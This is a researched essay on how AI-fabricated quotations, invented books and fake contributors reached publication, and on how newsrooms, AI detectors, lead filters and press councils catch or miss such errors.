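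Suppose she looks for the quotation in the source instead. An invented quotation is missing 99 per cent of the time, and a real one is missing 2 per cent of the time because of typing slips. If she can't find it, the chance that it is invented rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3, which is easily enough to justify a call to the reporter. If she does find it, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Checking the quotation against the source would still work if these figures were somewhat different, because the result depends heavily on whether the quotation is real.

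An editor could have checked each quotation in the Ars story in seconds by searching Shambaugh's post for a few words of it. Aftermath notes that the post was only a couple of pages of plain English. The *Berlingske* sentence needs slightly more care because its second half matches the report word for word. An editor who searched only for that half would find it and move on, and would notice the missing uncertainty only by comparing the full sentences. To check the Poilievre quotation, she would need the video or a reliable transcript. If an expert was interviewed by phone, she would need the recording or the reporter's notes, or would have to ask the expert.

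### Who noticed

People outside the editing process spotted the errors in all five cases. Shambaugh and Ars readers noticed the false quotations in the Ars story, and the site took it down the same Friday. Aftermath points out that publications normally correct an inaccurate story rather than delete it. Edwards said he had asked his boss to pull the story because he was too ill to fix it. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published an apology that Sunday.

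On 15 April, the day after the *Times* published the article, a reader called Iris asked where the Poilievre quotation came from. She posted the question under Stevis-Gridneff's post on Bluesky, a social network, and wrote that she had looked up his March speeches and couldn't find it. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation had by then also appeared in print, on page A7. The spokesperson told Cyca that the correction was delayed because the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user. Iris had checked the quotation quickly, but she posted her finding where nobody responsible for corrections was looking.

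Rival journalists found the others. A reporter at *Information* alerted *Berlingske*. Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the *Times*, phoned Rosenbaum five days after his book came out to ask about a quotation from an anonymous researcher, and the *Times* put the story on its front page two days later. The *Times* had corrected an invented quotation of its own less than three weeks before. Vandermeersch delayed the longest and had the weakest excuse. According to Tobitt, he realised late in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, but he left them uncorrected until van den Bos's investigation in March.

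This record makes editors look worse than they are, because false quotations that editors remove before publication rarely become news. It also probably understates how many false quotations are published. Shambaugh had good reason to read an article about himself closely, and readers could check Poilievre's quotation against his public speeches. A quotation from an obscure report, or from an expert who doesn't exist, may never be read by anyone who can contradict it.

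### The reporter or the newsroom

Edwards wrote that the mistake was "no one's fault but my own" and that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had trusted him to supply accurate quotations. Fisher apologized in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), calling the episode a serious failure of the site's standards and saying that somebody had not followed its rule on AI. Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of February. The *Times*'s correction was blunter: "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned."

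The reporters appear to have been at fault. They chose to use the tools, they alone knew which lines had come from a model, and they could have checked. They had far more control than the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. One of them, who covered AI and had the blog post open, knew the risk and had the means to check, even if a fever made it harder.

But the *Times*' policy also requires editors to review anything produced with AI, and its correction does not mention editors. Pixel Envy asks whether the newspaper could afford an editor to double-check quotations. Perhaps no editor knew that AI was involved, in which case the required review could not have worked as intended. A newsroom that relies on reporters to declare their use of AI will miss the uses they forget or prefer not to mention. Checking quotations regardless of their origin avoids this problem but takes time.

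Cyca puts more of the blame on the institution. She argues that a bureau chief sets the standard for the journalists who report to them, so the chief's own use of AI is arguably the newspaper's real policy, whatever the written one is. She also contrasts the mild wording of the correction with the *Times*' decision to stop working with a freelance critic who had used AI in a book review. Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* reports that the newspaper later reminded its freelancers of their AI policy. The newspaper describes the memo as periodic, so it may not have been a response to the Poilievre quotation. If it was, it went to the wrong people, because the reporter was on staff.

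O'Toole, whom Bell quotes, suspects that Vandermeersch's years as a newspaper executive had taught him to see AI as a way to cut jobs and raise profits. This may explain why publishers like AI, but it doesn't explain the false quotations well, since Vandermeersch was writing his own newsletter and says he was simply enthusiastic about the tools. His case also weakens the idea that expertise is enough protection. He had repeatedly warned colleagues about this mistake, Edwards covered AI for a living, and Rosenbaum was writing a book on the subject. These cases became famous partly because the writers knew the subject, so they don't show that experts are especially careless. They suggest, however, that telling reporters to be careful is not much of a safeguard.

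Both sides are partly right. Edwards should have checked the quotations, and Ars should have had a second person confirm that he had. The second check matters more for preventing future errors, because every newsroom will sometimes have a tired reporter in a hurry.

The rules in force were badly suited to the problem. Ars prohibited publishing AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and there for demonstration. Edwards broke that rule while believing he had kept it, and he still insisted afterwards that people had written the article's text. A ban on publishing such material does not tell reporters how to handle it in their notes. A more useful rule would require reporters to copy every quotation from the original and keep the link, page number or time in the recording beside it, so that another editor could check it quickly.

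Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* criticised Fisher's note for describing no steps to prevent a repeat. On 27 February, Ars Technica's creative director, Aurich Lawson, promised readers a guide to how the site does and does not use AI. *Berlingske* instead suspended its reporter and hired an outside consultant to review the reporter's other articles from that year. The consultant found small errors in four of them, none connected with AI, and the reporter returned to work in June. The review was a fair way to find out whether the reporter had done this repeatedly, but it does not explain how editors missed three untraceable professors. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*, quotes Jensen as conceding that the case had weakened the newspaper's credibility.

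Another Danish daily, *Politiken*, had trouble with a faulty fact box in 2025. Its editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, mentions it alongside *Berlingske*'s errors in Politiken's *Medier bliver nødt til at blive bedre til at forklare* (2026), where she argues that the press must disclose and correct its mistakes and allow open discussion of them. The *Times* fell short of this when it declined to tell Cyca which tool its reporter had used, or whether it permits AI-generated text in articles once someone has checked it.

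Punishment can also discourage reporters from disclosing their mistakes. Edwards asked for his story to be withdrawn the day it appeared, published a detailed account of his mistake and was out of a job within about two weeks. Ars may have had reasons it did not make public, and inventing quotations has traditionally ended careers. Still, a reporter who finds a false quotation that nobody else has noticed might see that outcome and keep quiet, as Vandermeersch did for months.

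## AI-written copy from suppliers and freelancers

The reporters at Ars Technica, the *Times* and *Berlingske* worked for the newsrooms that published their errors, but newspapers also buy copy from freelancers, guest columnists and from syndicates, which sell the same material to many papers. The editor who buys this copy has not watched the writer report it and may never have met them.

### The summer reading list

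On Sunday 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* came with "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide. Its reading list recommended 15 books by well-known authors, but NPR (2025) found that only five of the books existed. The invented ones included *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, attributed to Andy Weir (404 Media, *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*). *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had printed the same supplement three days earlier.

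The writer was Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer who assembled the package in February for King Features, a Hearst syndicate best known for comics (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He told Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he had asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and had not checked them. He also said he sent King Features a first draft, which it apparently distributed without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at the syndicate was responsible for editing his work. King Features forbids its freelancers to create content with AI and said Buscaglia had not disclosed using it.

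The *Sun-Times* did not read the supplement either. Its circulation department had made the deal with King Features to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section and that the company had never routinely reviewed King's inserts. It assumed that a supplier owned by a newspaper publisher would have an editorial process. The *Inquirer*'s publisher said that her newsroom was not involved in the supplement, though both papers had put their logos on the cover.

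So each company relied on a check that it thought somebody earlier in the chain had made. A very small check would have been enough. If an editor had picked three of the 15 titles at random and looked them up, the chance of hitting at least one invented book was:

1 − (5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13) ≈ 0.98

Other parts of the supplement would have taken longer to check. It quoted Mark Ellison as a coordinator for Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison is a real person who works in the region, but he runs his own company. He has never worked for the park service and had never communicated with Buscaglia. An editor searching for his name would have found a plausible match, and only a call or an email would have exposed the error.

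Readers spotted the invented books. On Monday evening, book blogger Tina TBR posted a photograph of the list, but the *Sun-Times* missed her post. One of her followers reposted the photograph at 6:04 the next morning. At 8:44 a colleague alerted Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, who thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke.

Buscaglia took the blame, and King Features dropped him. The *Inquirer* removed the supplement from its digital edition and said it was looking at ways to vet such content better. In a statement reprinted in Miller (2025), *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)*, the *Sun-Times* promised not to charge subscribers for the edition and called it "equally unacceptable" that the paper had not told readers who produced the section. Bell later counted her own quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes behind the episode. The company now requires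 licensed material to state where it comes from, and a new Standards team must review it with newsroom editors.

That review is the change most likely to matter. The Associated Press checks that its partners' AI policies are similar to its own, according to Reilly, in *More than 2 years after ChatGPT, newsrooms still struggle with AI's shortcomings*. But King Features already had a strict policy, so comparing policies would not have caught the reading list. Reading all 64 pages costs money, though, and the paper had bought the supplement to save money. Buscaglia, who freelanced at night after a day job, said he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words, which is unlikely to buy careful research.

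### Contributors who did not exist

Buscaglia was at least a real person whom reporters could phone. In August 2025 Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, received a pitch from "Margaux Blanchard" about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators trained in secret. Furedi couldn't find any trace of the town. Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. When he asked to see the requests, she ignored the question.

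Furedi alerted the trade publication Press Gazette. In *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) found that at least six publications had run Blanchard's work, much of it quoting people Tobitt could not trace. Blanchard sent editors links to her earlier articles, which made each new pitch more convincing.

Wired had published her story about couples who married inside games such as Minecraft. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* quotes at length from the magazine's unusually frank account of what went wrong. The edit raised "no alarms", and the writer answered notes promptly. Wired became suspicious after publication, when she could not supply the details its payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. It admitted that the story had not received a proper fact-check or a final edit by a more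 senior editor, both of which first-time contributors should generally get.

Business Insider removed two first-person essays by Blanchard and then investigated its other contributors. It took down 38 essays in all over doubts about the authors' identity or truthfulness. One contributor, "Nate Giovanni", claimed to have two teenage daughters and a toddler son in an essay from December 2024, and two sons aged eight and nine in another three months later. Neither essay would have looked wrong on its own, but an editor could have noticed the contradiction by comparing them. According to a *Washington Post* report that Slashdot relayed, Business Insider had not determined whether AI wrote the essays, and a person could have invented such details without it.

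The following table sets out how editors exposed false contributors in five cases that Tobitt describes.

| Publication | Did it publish? | First sign of trouble | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | Yes | Unusual payment request | Closer look at the story's details, further emails |
| Mississippi Free Press | Yes | Invoice in a different name | Dead social media links, another editor's experience |
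| Dispatch | No | Pitch sounded like ChatGPT | No trace of the town, no records |
| The Local (Toronto) | No | Bylines from widely scattered places | A doctor said the interview never happened |
| The Grind (Toronto) | No | Writer of a local story lived abroad | The writer admitted inventing people and places |

Only Furedi first became suspicious because of the prose. The Mississippi Free Press's opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, wrote that the column "didn't seem out of the ordinary", and Nicholas Hune-Brown of The Local called one published article by the writer he suspected "a good ChatGPT piece". Style was more useful once an editor was already suspicious. Hune-Brown then noticed rote phrasing in the emails, and The Grind's editors reread their other commissions and found seven more articles that they strongly suspected. Some of the writers of those articles supplied fake phone numbers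 for their interviewees.

The two publications in the table that printed a fake both learned of it through their accounts departments. This is an unreliable safeguard, because a fraudster with a bank account in the right name would have been paid, and the case would not appear in any list of known fakes. Asking for sources' contact details before publication, and calling one or two of them, checks both the story and the writer. One magazine editor found another test by accident while rejecting a pitch from Blanchard. The editor made up an example to show what the pitch lacked, and Blanchard replied that she would interview the made-up person.

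### What an AI detector measures

Many editors would rather paste a suspicious article into an AI detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, describe a detector that shows its evidence. Part of that evidence is how predictable the wording is, which it measures with a quantity called conditional probability curvature:

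d = (L − μ) / σ

L is the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the words in the text. μ is the average of the same quantity for other words the model might have chosen in those places, and σ is how much it varies. A high d means that the author often chose words the model rates as likely, which models do more consistently than people. The detector also uses a score from a neural network that other researchers trained on human and machine texts, and 15 measures of style, such as average word length and the number of commas. A set of decision trees combines these inputs into a probability that AI wrote the text, and the detector labels the text "AI" if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

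None of these measurements involves looking anything up, so a detector can test whether AI wrote a text but not whether the text is true. If ChatGPT wrote the whole summer reading list, a perfect detector would flag the entry for a real book, Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*, just as strongly as the entry for the invented *Tidewater*. It would probably pass the Ars Technica story, because people wrote nearly all of it.

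A detector's score of 80 per cent can be trusted as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that AI wrote about 80 per cent of the texts that get that score. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do not assume that the neural network inside their own system is calibrated. On its own, the network gave 27.6 per cent of human texts a score of at least one half. In their test, the combined system wrongly flagged only 71 of 1,340 human texts, or 5.3 per cent, and caught 96.4 per cent of AI texts.

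Suppose a features desk receives 1,000 submissions and AI wrote 50 of them. With those error rates, the detector flags 48 of the 50, along with about 50 of the 950 that people wrote. An editor who accuses the writer of a flagged article therefore has roughly an even chance of accusing an honest one, even though the detector is right about 95 per cent of the time. If AI wrote half of the submissions, about 95 per cent of the flags would be correct. The editor usually doesn't know what share of the submissions AI wrote, and can't work it out from an article's score.

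A better detector would change these numbers a lot. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, about 98 per cent of the flags would be correct even on the first desk. But an editor would need good evidence that this rate applied to her contributors, and such evidence is hard to find. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested their own system on the same kinds of text and AI models they had trained it on, and they warn that the results do not show how well it would work on others. They did not test commercial detectors, which may be better or worse.

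Wired's experience is only one case, but it came from real use. When the payment request made an editor suspicious, the editor ran Blanchard's story through two detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. Wired kept investigating, but a busier editor might have accepted the two results and paid her.

False positives from AI detectors mostly hurt the writer. An accusation can end a freelancer's relationship with a publication, and if an editor quietly declines a pitch, the freelancer may never learn why. When a piece gets a high score, it is therefore sensible to ask the writer for notes, recordings and sources' phone numbers. An honest reporter can usually supply these, and they also help the editor check the facts.

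### The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal

Two opinion pieces in August 2026 raised a different problem, because both authors were real, well known and willing to admit using AI. The first was a *Financial Times* column on Donald Trump's tariffs by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, who had condensed his draft with AI. The commercial detector Pangram rated it 79 per cent AI. Pangram also classed the text as a mix of human and AI writing, so the figure is better read as an estimate of how much of the column AI wrote than as the chance that AI was involved. The newspaper left the column online, under its note about the breach.

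Less than two weeks later, Tobitt reports, Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* article by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller as 100 per cent AI. Druckenmiller had criticised a plan by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to buy back government bonds. "Of course I used AI," he said, though he denied that it had written the whole thing and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. Even a score of 100 per cent leaves questions for the author, because a detector analyses only the finished wording and cannot determine whose argument it was or how many drafts he discarded.

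The *Journal* defended the piece. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said what matters is whether an article reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. The *FT*, by contrast, applied a rule about how contributors write.

Gigot's standard would have excluded Blanchard, who did not exist and so had no standing. It suits Druckenmiller, because readers mainly wanted to know what he thought of Bessent's plan. But they might also have wanted to know that AI had helped write his article. The *FT* told its readers that AI had helped write Hausmann's column, and did not withdraw it. The *Journal* had published no AI guidelines for contributors, so Druckenmiller had less reason than Hausmann to think he should disclose his use of AI.

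Other papers have been stricter. *The Sydney Morning Herald* removed an article by Cath Ellis, a professor who had given an AI assistant 40,000 words of her own material to draft from. The Australian site Crikey took down four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread and to suggest subheadings and better phrasing. Crikey's editor-in-chief conceded that the site had never sent Tarnawsky its guidelines. That makes the removal look harsh, since a contributor can't be expected to declare something that nobody has asked about.

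None of these four disputes was about a factual error. But opinion articles contain facts too, and a model can supply a wrong figure to support an opinion the author sincerely holds. An editor would have had to check Druckenmiller's claims about the bond market regardless of how Pangram classified his prose.

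## Political labels at the Los Angeles Times and models that filter the news

In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* began showing readers a model's analysis of its columns, including their political position, which let readers object to labels they thought were wrong. An editor who runs a column through an AI detector, by contrast, can keep the result private. When a newsroom uses a model to filter leads for reporters, nobody outside the newsroom can object to the leads it wrongly rejects.

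### Insights

In late 2024 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the medical entrepreneur who owns the Los Angeles Times, blocked its editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris for president and suggested that the paper had become an "echo chamber" for the left. The paper's article *Patrick Soon-Shiong's controversial shakeup at the L.A. Times* (2024) reports that he then announced a digital "bias meter" that would alert readers to the ideological tilt of the paper's content.

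The meter never appeared, but on 3 March 2025 the paper launched a related feature called Insights. In *A letter to readers*, Soon-Shiong (2025) explained that the paper could now mark anything written from a point of view as "Voices", including reviews and news commentary as well as editorials. Some would carry a button leading to an AI-generated analysis, which estimated where the piece fell on the political spectrum, summarised its argument and offered different views from other sources.

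Journalists did not review any of this. Soon-Shiong's letter says that the editorial staff do not create the analysis, and PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* quotes a notice that they do not edit it either. Soon-Shiong asked readers to report errors. This was a weaker arrangement than those at CNET and Cleveland.com, which both promised that a person would read the model's work before publication. The notice may have protected the journalists' reputations, but the newspaper published the analysis under its own name, and Soon-Shiong had ordered the changes.

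### The note about the Klan

The first embarrassment came within a day. *Times* columnist Gustavo Arellano had argued that Anaheim should not forget the Ku Klux Klan's role in its history. Insights added a note that local accounts occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

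According to Michael Davis's commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), *New York Times* reporter Ryan Mac drew attention to the note on Bluesky, many people took it as sympathy for the Klan, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The *Los Angeles Times* removed Insights from the column on the Tuesday, 24 hours after the launch, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

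The note was better than its reputation, because its last four words criticise the accounts it describes. Arellano complained that news reports had left those words out, and Associated Press' *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) still quoted the note without them six weeks later. According to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, managing editor Hector Becerra told a staff meeting in April that the note "did not defend the KKK", but that its wording was so passive and backwards that people misread it.

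The main fault was probably where the note appeared. The note supported Arellano's column, which was partly about how local histories had played down the Klan, but Insights presented it as a further perspective. An editor who had just read the column could have spotted this at once, though comparing the note with its source would not have revealed it.

Arellano thought the two other notes on his column were worse, calling them "wildly out of context". One cited critics who felt that dwelling on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city. These notes attracted much less attention. A newsroom that waits for complaints will therefore hear about the output that looks worst in a screenshot, which may not be the most seriously flawed.

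Insights stayed on other opinion pieces. Becerra thanked God that the paper had no real bias meter. Mariel Garza, who had resigned as editorials editor over the Harris decision, told the Associated Press (AP) that the idea of a meter was "kind of an insult to intelligence". Management did not answer the AP's questions about how readers were responding. Soon-Shiong had defended the general plan in December, before the launch, saying people needed to respect different opinions and stop being so polarised.

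### When "center-left" is a mistake

Insights labelled a *Times* column by Matt K. Lewis "center-left", though Lewis describes himself as a Reagan Republican and once worked for Tucker Carlson's *Daily Caller*. The column attacked the callousness of Donald Trump's deportations and budget cuts. Lewis liked the feature and thought its counterarguments were fair, but he took the label as a sign that such labels don't mean much.

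Euronews (2025) found the same label on a column about how Democrats could connect with working-class voters, and Davis found it on another column he tried. Three columns are too few to show that the model favoured this label. The Los Angeles Times's opinion pages are known for being liberal, so the label may often have been accurate.

It is unclear whether the label on Lewis's column was wrong. "Center-left" is defensible if the label describes a column's attitude to Trump, but less so if it describes the principles behind the argument, because a conservative can object to cruelty without moving left. Soon-Shiong's letter does not define the categories, so an editor can only disagree with a label, whereas she can correct a wrong vote count by checking it against the recording of the meeting.

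Blind double labelling would show whether the categories mean anything to the paper's own staff. Two editors label the same columns separately, without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Hiding the model's answers guards against automation bias. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of columns on which the editors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each editor calls 80 columns in 100 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of columns by chance. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, κ is only 0.25. With agreement that poor, the paper has no standard for judging the model and would do better not to publish the label.

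If the editors do agree, the next step is to count the model's errors separately for each side. If they label 80 columns left-leaning and 20 right-leaning, a model that labels everything left-leaning is right 80 per cent of the time but mislabels all 20 right-leaning columns. An editor could also swap the party names in a column without changing the argument. If the model's label changes, the model is probably relying on the names, although some arguments really do depend on who is in power.

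A bias score from another model is a poor substitute for these tests. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a demonstration system that drafts news articles from online discussions, highlights sentences a classifier rates as biased, and offers neutral rewrites. The rewrites cut the estimated probability of bias by 82 to 92 per cent, depending on the version. But that estimate came from a bias detector, so a rewrite could score well by dropping the words the detector reacts to, even if Republicans or Democrats wouldn't find the result fairer. The detector also works sentence by sentence, and it can't flag an argument that the article leaves out.

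### A filter for one reporter's beat

A newsroom filter labels items by how newsworthy they are. Hagar, Silver and colleagues at Northwestern University tested language models on this task in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025). They chose a beat they knew well, the use of generative AI in newsrooms, and counted any specific example of a newsroom using the technology as a lead.

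The researchers prompted a model to list every such example in an article and rate its newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The criteria were relevance to current issues, impact on many people, potential for controversy, and whether a general audience could understand it, with the last counting double. Three of the researchers then read 20 randomly chosen articles and extracted 75 examples by hand, so the team could count the examples each model missed.

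| Model | Found, of 75 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 3 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 65 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 15 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 24 | 7 |

All five models come from OpenAI and are now well out of date. GPT-5, the newest of them, missed five times as many examples as o3 and raised the most false alarms. A newsroom that upgrades its model should therefore test the filter again, even if the prompt hasn't changed. The team refined the prompt on articles from the same collection, which may have inflated the results.

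The newsworthiness ratings were much less reliable, including the human ones. Kappa between the researchers ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, although they had all worked on the same project and knew the beat. o3 came within one point of the average human rating 86 per cent of the time, and o4-mini did so 92 per cent of the time.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because a five-point scale limits how large an error can be. The study's error statistics imply that the human averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.67 points. A program that gave every example the overall average score would therefore have had a typical error of about 0.67 points, compared with 1.0 for o3 and 0.9 for o4-mini. Unlike a constant score, the models' scores did give some information about which examples were better, with correlations of up to 0.52. The models were more useful for roughly ranking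 leads than for deciding which ones met a fixed threshold.

The team then ran the filter for a week with o3. It processed 89 articles from Google Alerts and extracted 274 examples. One of the researchers, who reports on the beat, assessed a random sample of 20. The average scores were close, at 3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter, but their scores on individual examples were within one point of each other only 47 per cent of the time.

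Where the model and the reporter disagreed, the model tended to overrate vague descriptions such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which the reporter would not have pursued without concrete details. It tended to underrate examples with practical effects but less impressive technology. Four of the 20 were duplicates, because the model processed each article separately and couldn't detect that another had covered the same thing. The summaries also lacked much of what a reporter needs to start work, such as a named contact or the date a tool went into use.

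The reporter did find the monitoring itself useful, along with the standard format and the removal of obvious noise. Three examples in the sample were new to the reporter, and both the reporter and the model rated them highly. A typical run took about 12 minutes and cost 15 cents, so even a few new leads a week would justify the expense.

When scores of 4 or more counted as high, the model caught half of the examples that the reporter rated highly. But the reporter saw only examples that o3 had already extracted, so this figure leaves out anything o3 skipped in the 89 articles and anything in articles that Google Alerts never delivered. The first test could measure misses because three people had read the articles in full, but a newsroom that uses a filter to avoid that reading won't do this every day.

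### Ten missing stories

Suppose 1,000 items arrive in a week and 50 of them matter. The filter passes 40 of those 50, along with 95 that don't matter, so the editor receives 135 items. She can spot the 95 false alarms by reading what she receives, but she never sees the ten important items that the filter missed.

Those 135 items would look the same to the editor if the filter had missed 100 important stories instead of ten. She is likely to complain about the 95 irrelevant items, and the obvious fix is to raise the score an item needs to get through. That will look like an improvement to her, but it usually makes the filter miss more important stories.

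The filter is still worth having. If she read 135 of the 1,000 items at random, she would expect to find about seven of the 50 that matter, compared with 40 with the filter. Reporters without a filter miss stories too, and nobody keeps a list of those either. But a filter applies the same criteria to every item, every day, so if those criteria give a subject too little weight, that subject may disappear from the paper's coverage.

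Researchers have tested explanations of reliability classifiers' scores with journalists, but such explanations help only if somebody opens the item. To find items that the filter should have kept, the editor has to read some of the 865 it rejected.

### Auditing the rejected items

Suppose she picks 100 of the 865 at random. The chance that none of the ten misses is among them is:

(765/865) × (764/864) × … × (756/856) ≈ 0.29

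Each fraction is the chance that one more miss falls outside her sample, given that the earlier ones did. So about 29 per cent of the time she would find no misses and might conclude that the filter was working perfectly. Even if the rejected pile held 24 misses, which would mean the filter was losing more than a third of the stories that matter, a check of 100 items would find none of them about one time in 20.

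For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, she would have to read 223 rejected items. That is a lot for one week, but she can spread the work over several. If the filter misses ten stories every week and she checks 100 rejected items a week, the chance of finding none in four weeks is below 1 per cent. At 20 seconds an item, this takes a little over half an hour a week.

She can also choose a better sample. Misses probably cluster just below the cut-off score, so it makes sense to read more items there, along with some of the lowest-scoring items in case the model scored an important one very low. She can also run the original tips or press releases behind old stories that turned out to be important through the filter to see whether they pass. Looking up rivals' stories among the rejected items takes even less work, but it finds only the misses that somebody else reported,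 and the public loses most when nobody reported the story.

The filter may miss some groups' stories more often than others', and finding a few misses won't show which groups are affected. Suppose ten of the 50 important items come from neighbourhood groups that write in Spanish, and the filter finds four of those and 36 of the other 40. It finds 80 per cent overall, but only 40 per cent of the Spanish items and 90 per cent of the rest. A random check would contain too few Spanish items to show this reliably, so the editor would have to sample them on purpose. She could do the same with press releases from each party on the council.

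All these checks depend on someone deciding what mattered, and the researchers in Hagar and colleagues' study often disagreed about that. Two editors should judge the audited items separately. The items should include some that the filter passed, shown in random order and without scores, so that neither editor knows which ones the filter rejected. If both editors think a rejected item deserved a reporter's time, the newsroom has good evidence that the filter missed it, but if only one does, the editors may just have different tastes.

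### What a chatbot leaves out

An audit like this needs a set of rejected items. When a reporter asks a chatbot to research a subject, there usually isn't one, because the chatbot searches, selects and summarises before the reporter sees anything.

Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia about such tools. A journalist at a commercial news organisation in China asked a model for Arabic material on a foundation in the Middle East, and it found none. It also couldn't access WeChat's Official Accounts, where many Chinese companies publish announcements that appear nowhere else. When she researched a subject she had covered before, the answer consisted entirely of her own earlier stories. Fact-checking would have found no errors in that answer, since her stories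 were presumably accurate.

On 31 October 2026 the researchers asked GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3, all with web access, how long a factory's groundwater permit lasts and how much water it allows the factory to extract. A public investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV gives both figures. GPT-6 and Claude could not find them, and Gemini incorrectly answered 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres. When the researchers supplied the article's web address, all three models correctly answered 2042 and 1.3 million cubic metres a year.

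A reporter who reads that a chatbot couldn't find something knows to keep looking, and one who checks Gemini's figures would discover that they were wrong. It is harder to notice that an accurate answer is incomplete. The researchers also asked for the alternative estimate of excess deaths in a study of heat waves in northern China. The study's main analysis estimated 1,036 deaths, and a supplementary table gave the alternative, 1,308. All three systems referred to the main findings, and none gave the alternative. A reporter who had asked a more general question would have had no reason to suspect that a second estimate existed.

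The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how omissions happen, so the cases don't show how common omissions are. The team also didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine. A reporter who always phones the same three experts leaves people out too, and one interviewee at a German public broadcaster thought AI could help journalists get beyond such habits. A search engine, however, lists results a reporter can scroll through, including ones she decides not to open.

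Most interviewees treated gaps in their own research tools as problems of accuracy or prompting that they could fix by rewording the question or doing the work themselves. They worried about narrow perspectives mainly when discussing news personalised for audiences. Yu and colleagues suggest that newsrooms should review the prompts and custom assistants their staff use repeatedly, and compare what different tools and conventional reporting find on the same task. This would be most useful for subjects a newsroom covers often, where a source missing from the tool will be missing from many stories.

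A model can also omit information after an editor has approved a story, if it then rewrites the story for different readers. Yu and colleagues had four models adapt 12 articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences. For each article, a researcher first listed two to four pieces of information that readers needed to understand it, and a journalist checked the list. Another model did most of the scoring, and a manual review of 103 of its judgments showed substantial agreement.

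Every version kept the main idea, but on average the versions kept only about 75 per cent of the essential information. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that by about five percentage points. The models also left out different information for different readers. About a third of the essential information in Gemini's versions for intermediate language learners and for specialists appeared in only one of the two.

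An editor can't read a thousand versions of every story, as one interviewee pointed out. But unlike a reporter using a chatbot for research, she has the complete original. She can list the essential facts once, when she approves the story, and software can then flag any version that seems to lack one.

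## Rulings by press councils and an arbitrator

In most of the cases so far, the newsroom itself decided what to correct and whom to blame, whereas a press council judges the newsroom from outside. In March 2026 the German Press Council reprimanded Business Insider's German site over a first-person essay attributed to an author who did not exist. In the United States, unionised journalists took Politico to an arbitrator over two AI tools, and Politico eventually withdrew both.

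### An essay about working from home

The essay ran under a woman's name. Its headline, in translation, described a writer who had a toddler and a remote job that had fulfilled her but also made her lonely. In *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the press council Deutscher Presserat says that an AI wrote the essay and that the site later deleted it.

The complaints committee found that the essay seriously breached the press code's clause 2, which requires due care, and clause 3, which requires newsrooms to correct their errors. It also found a breach of clause 1, on truthfulness, and said this breach greatly damages the media's reputation and credibility.

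The committee published only one sentence of reasoning, but the logic is fairly easy to reconstruct. The central claim of a personal essay is that somebody lived through the events. If that person does not exist, correcting a date or a figure cannot fix the text. Due care would have meant confirming that the author was real, which can be done with a phone call.
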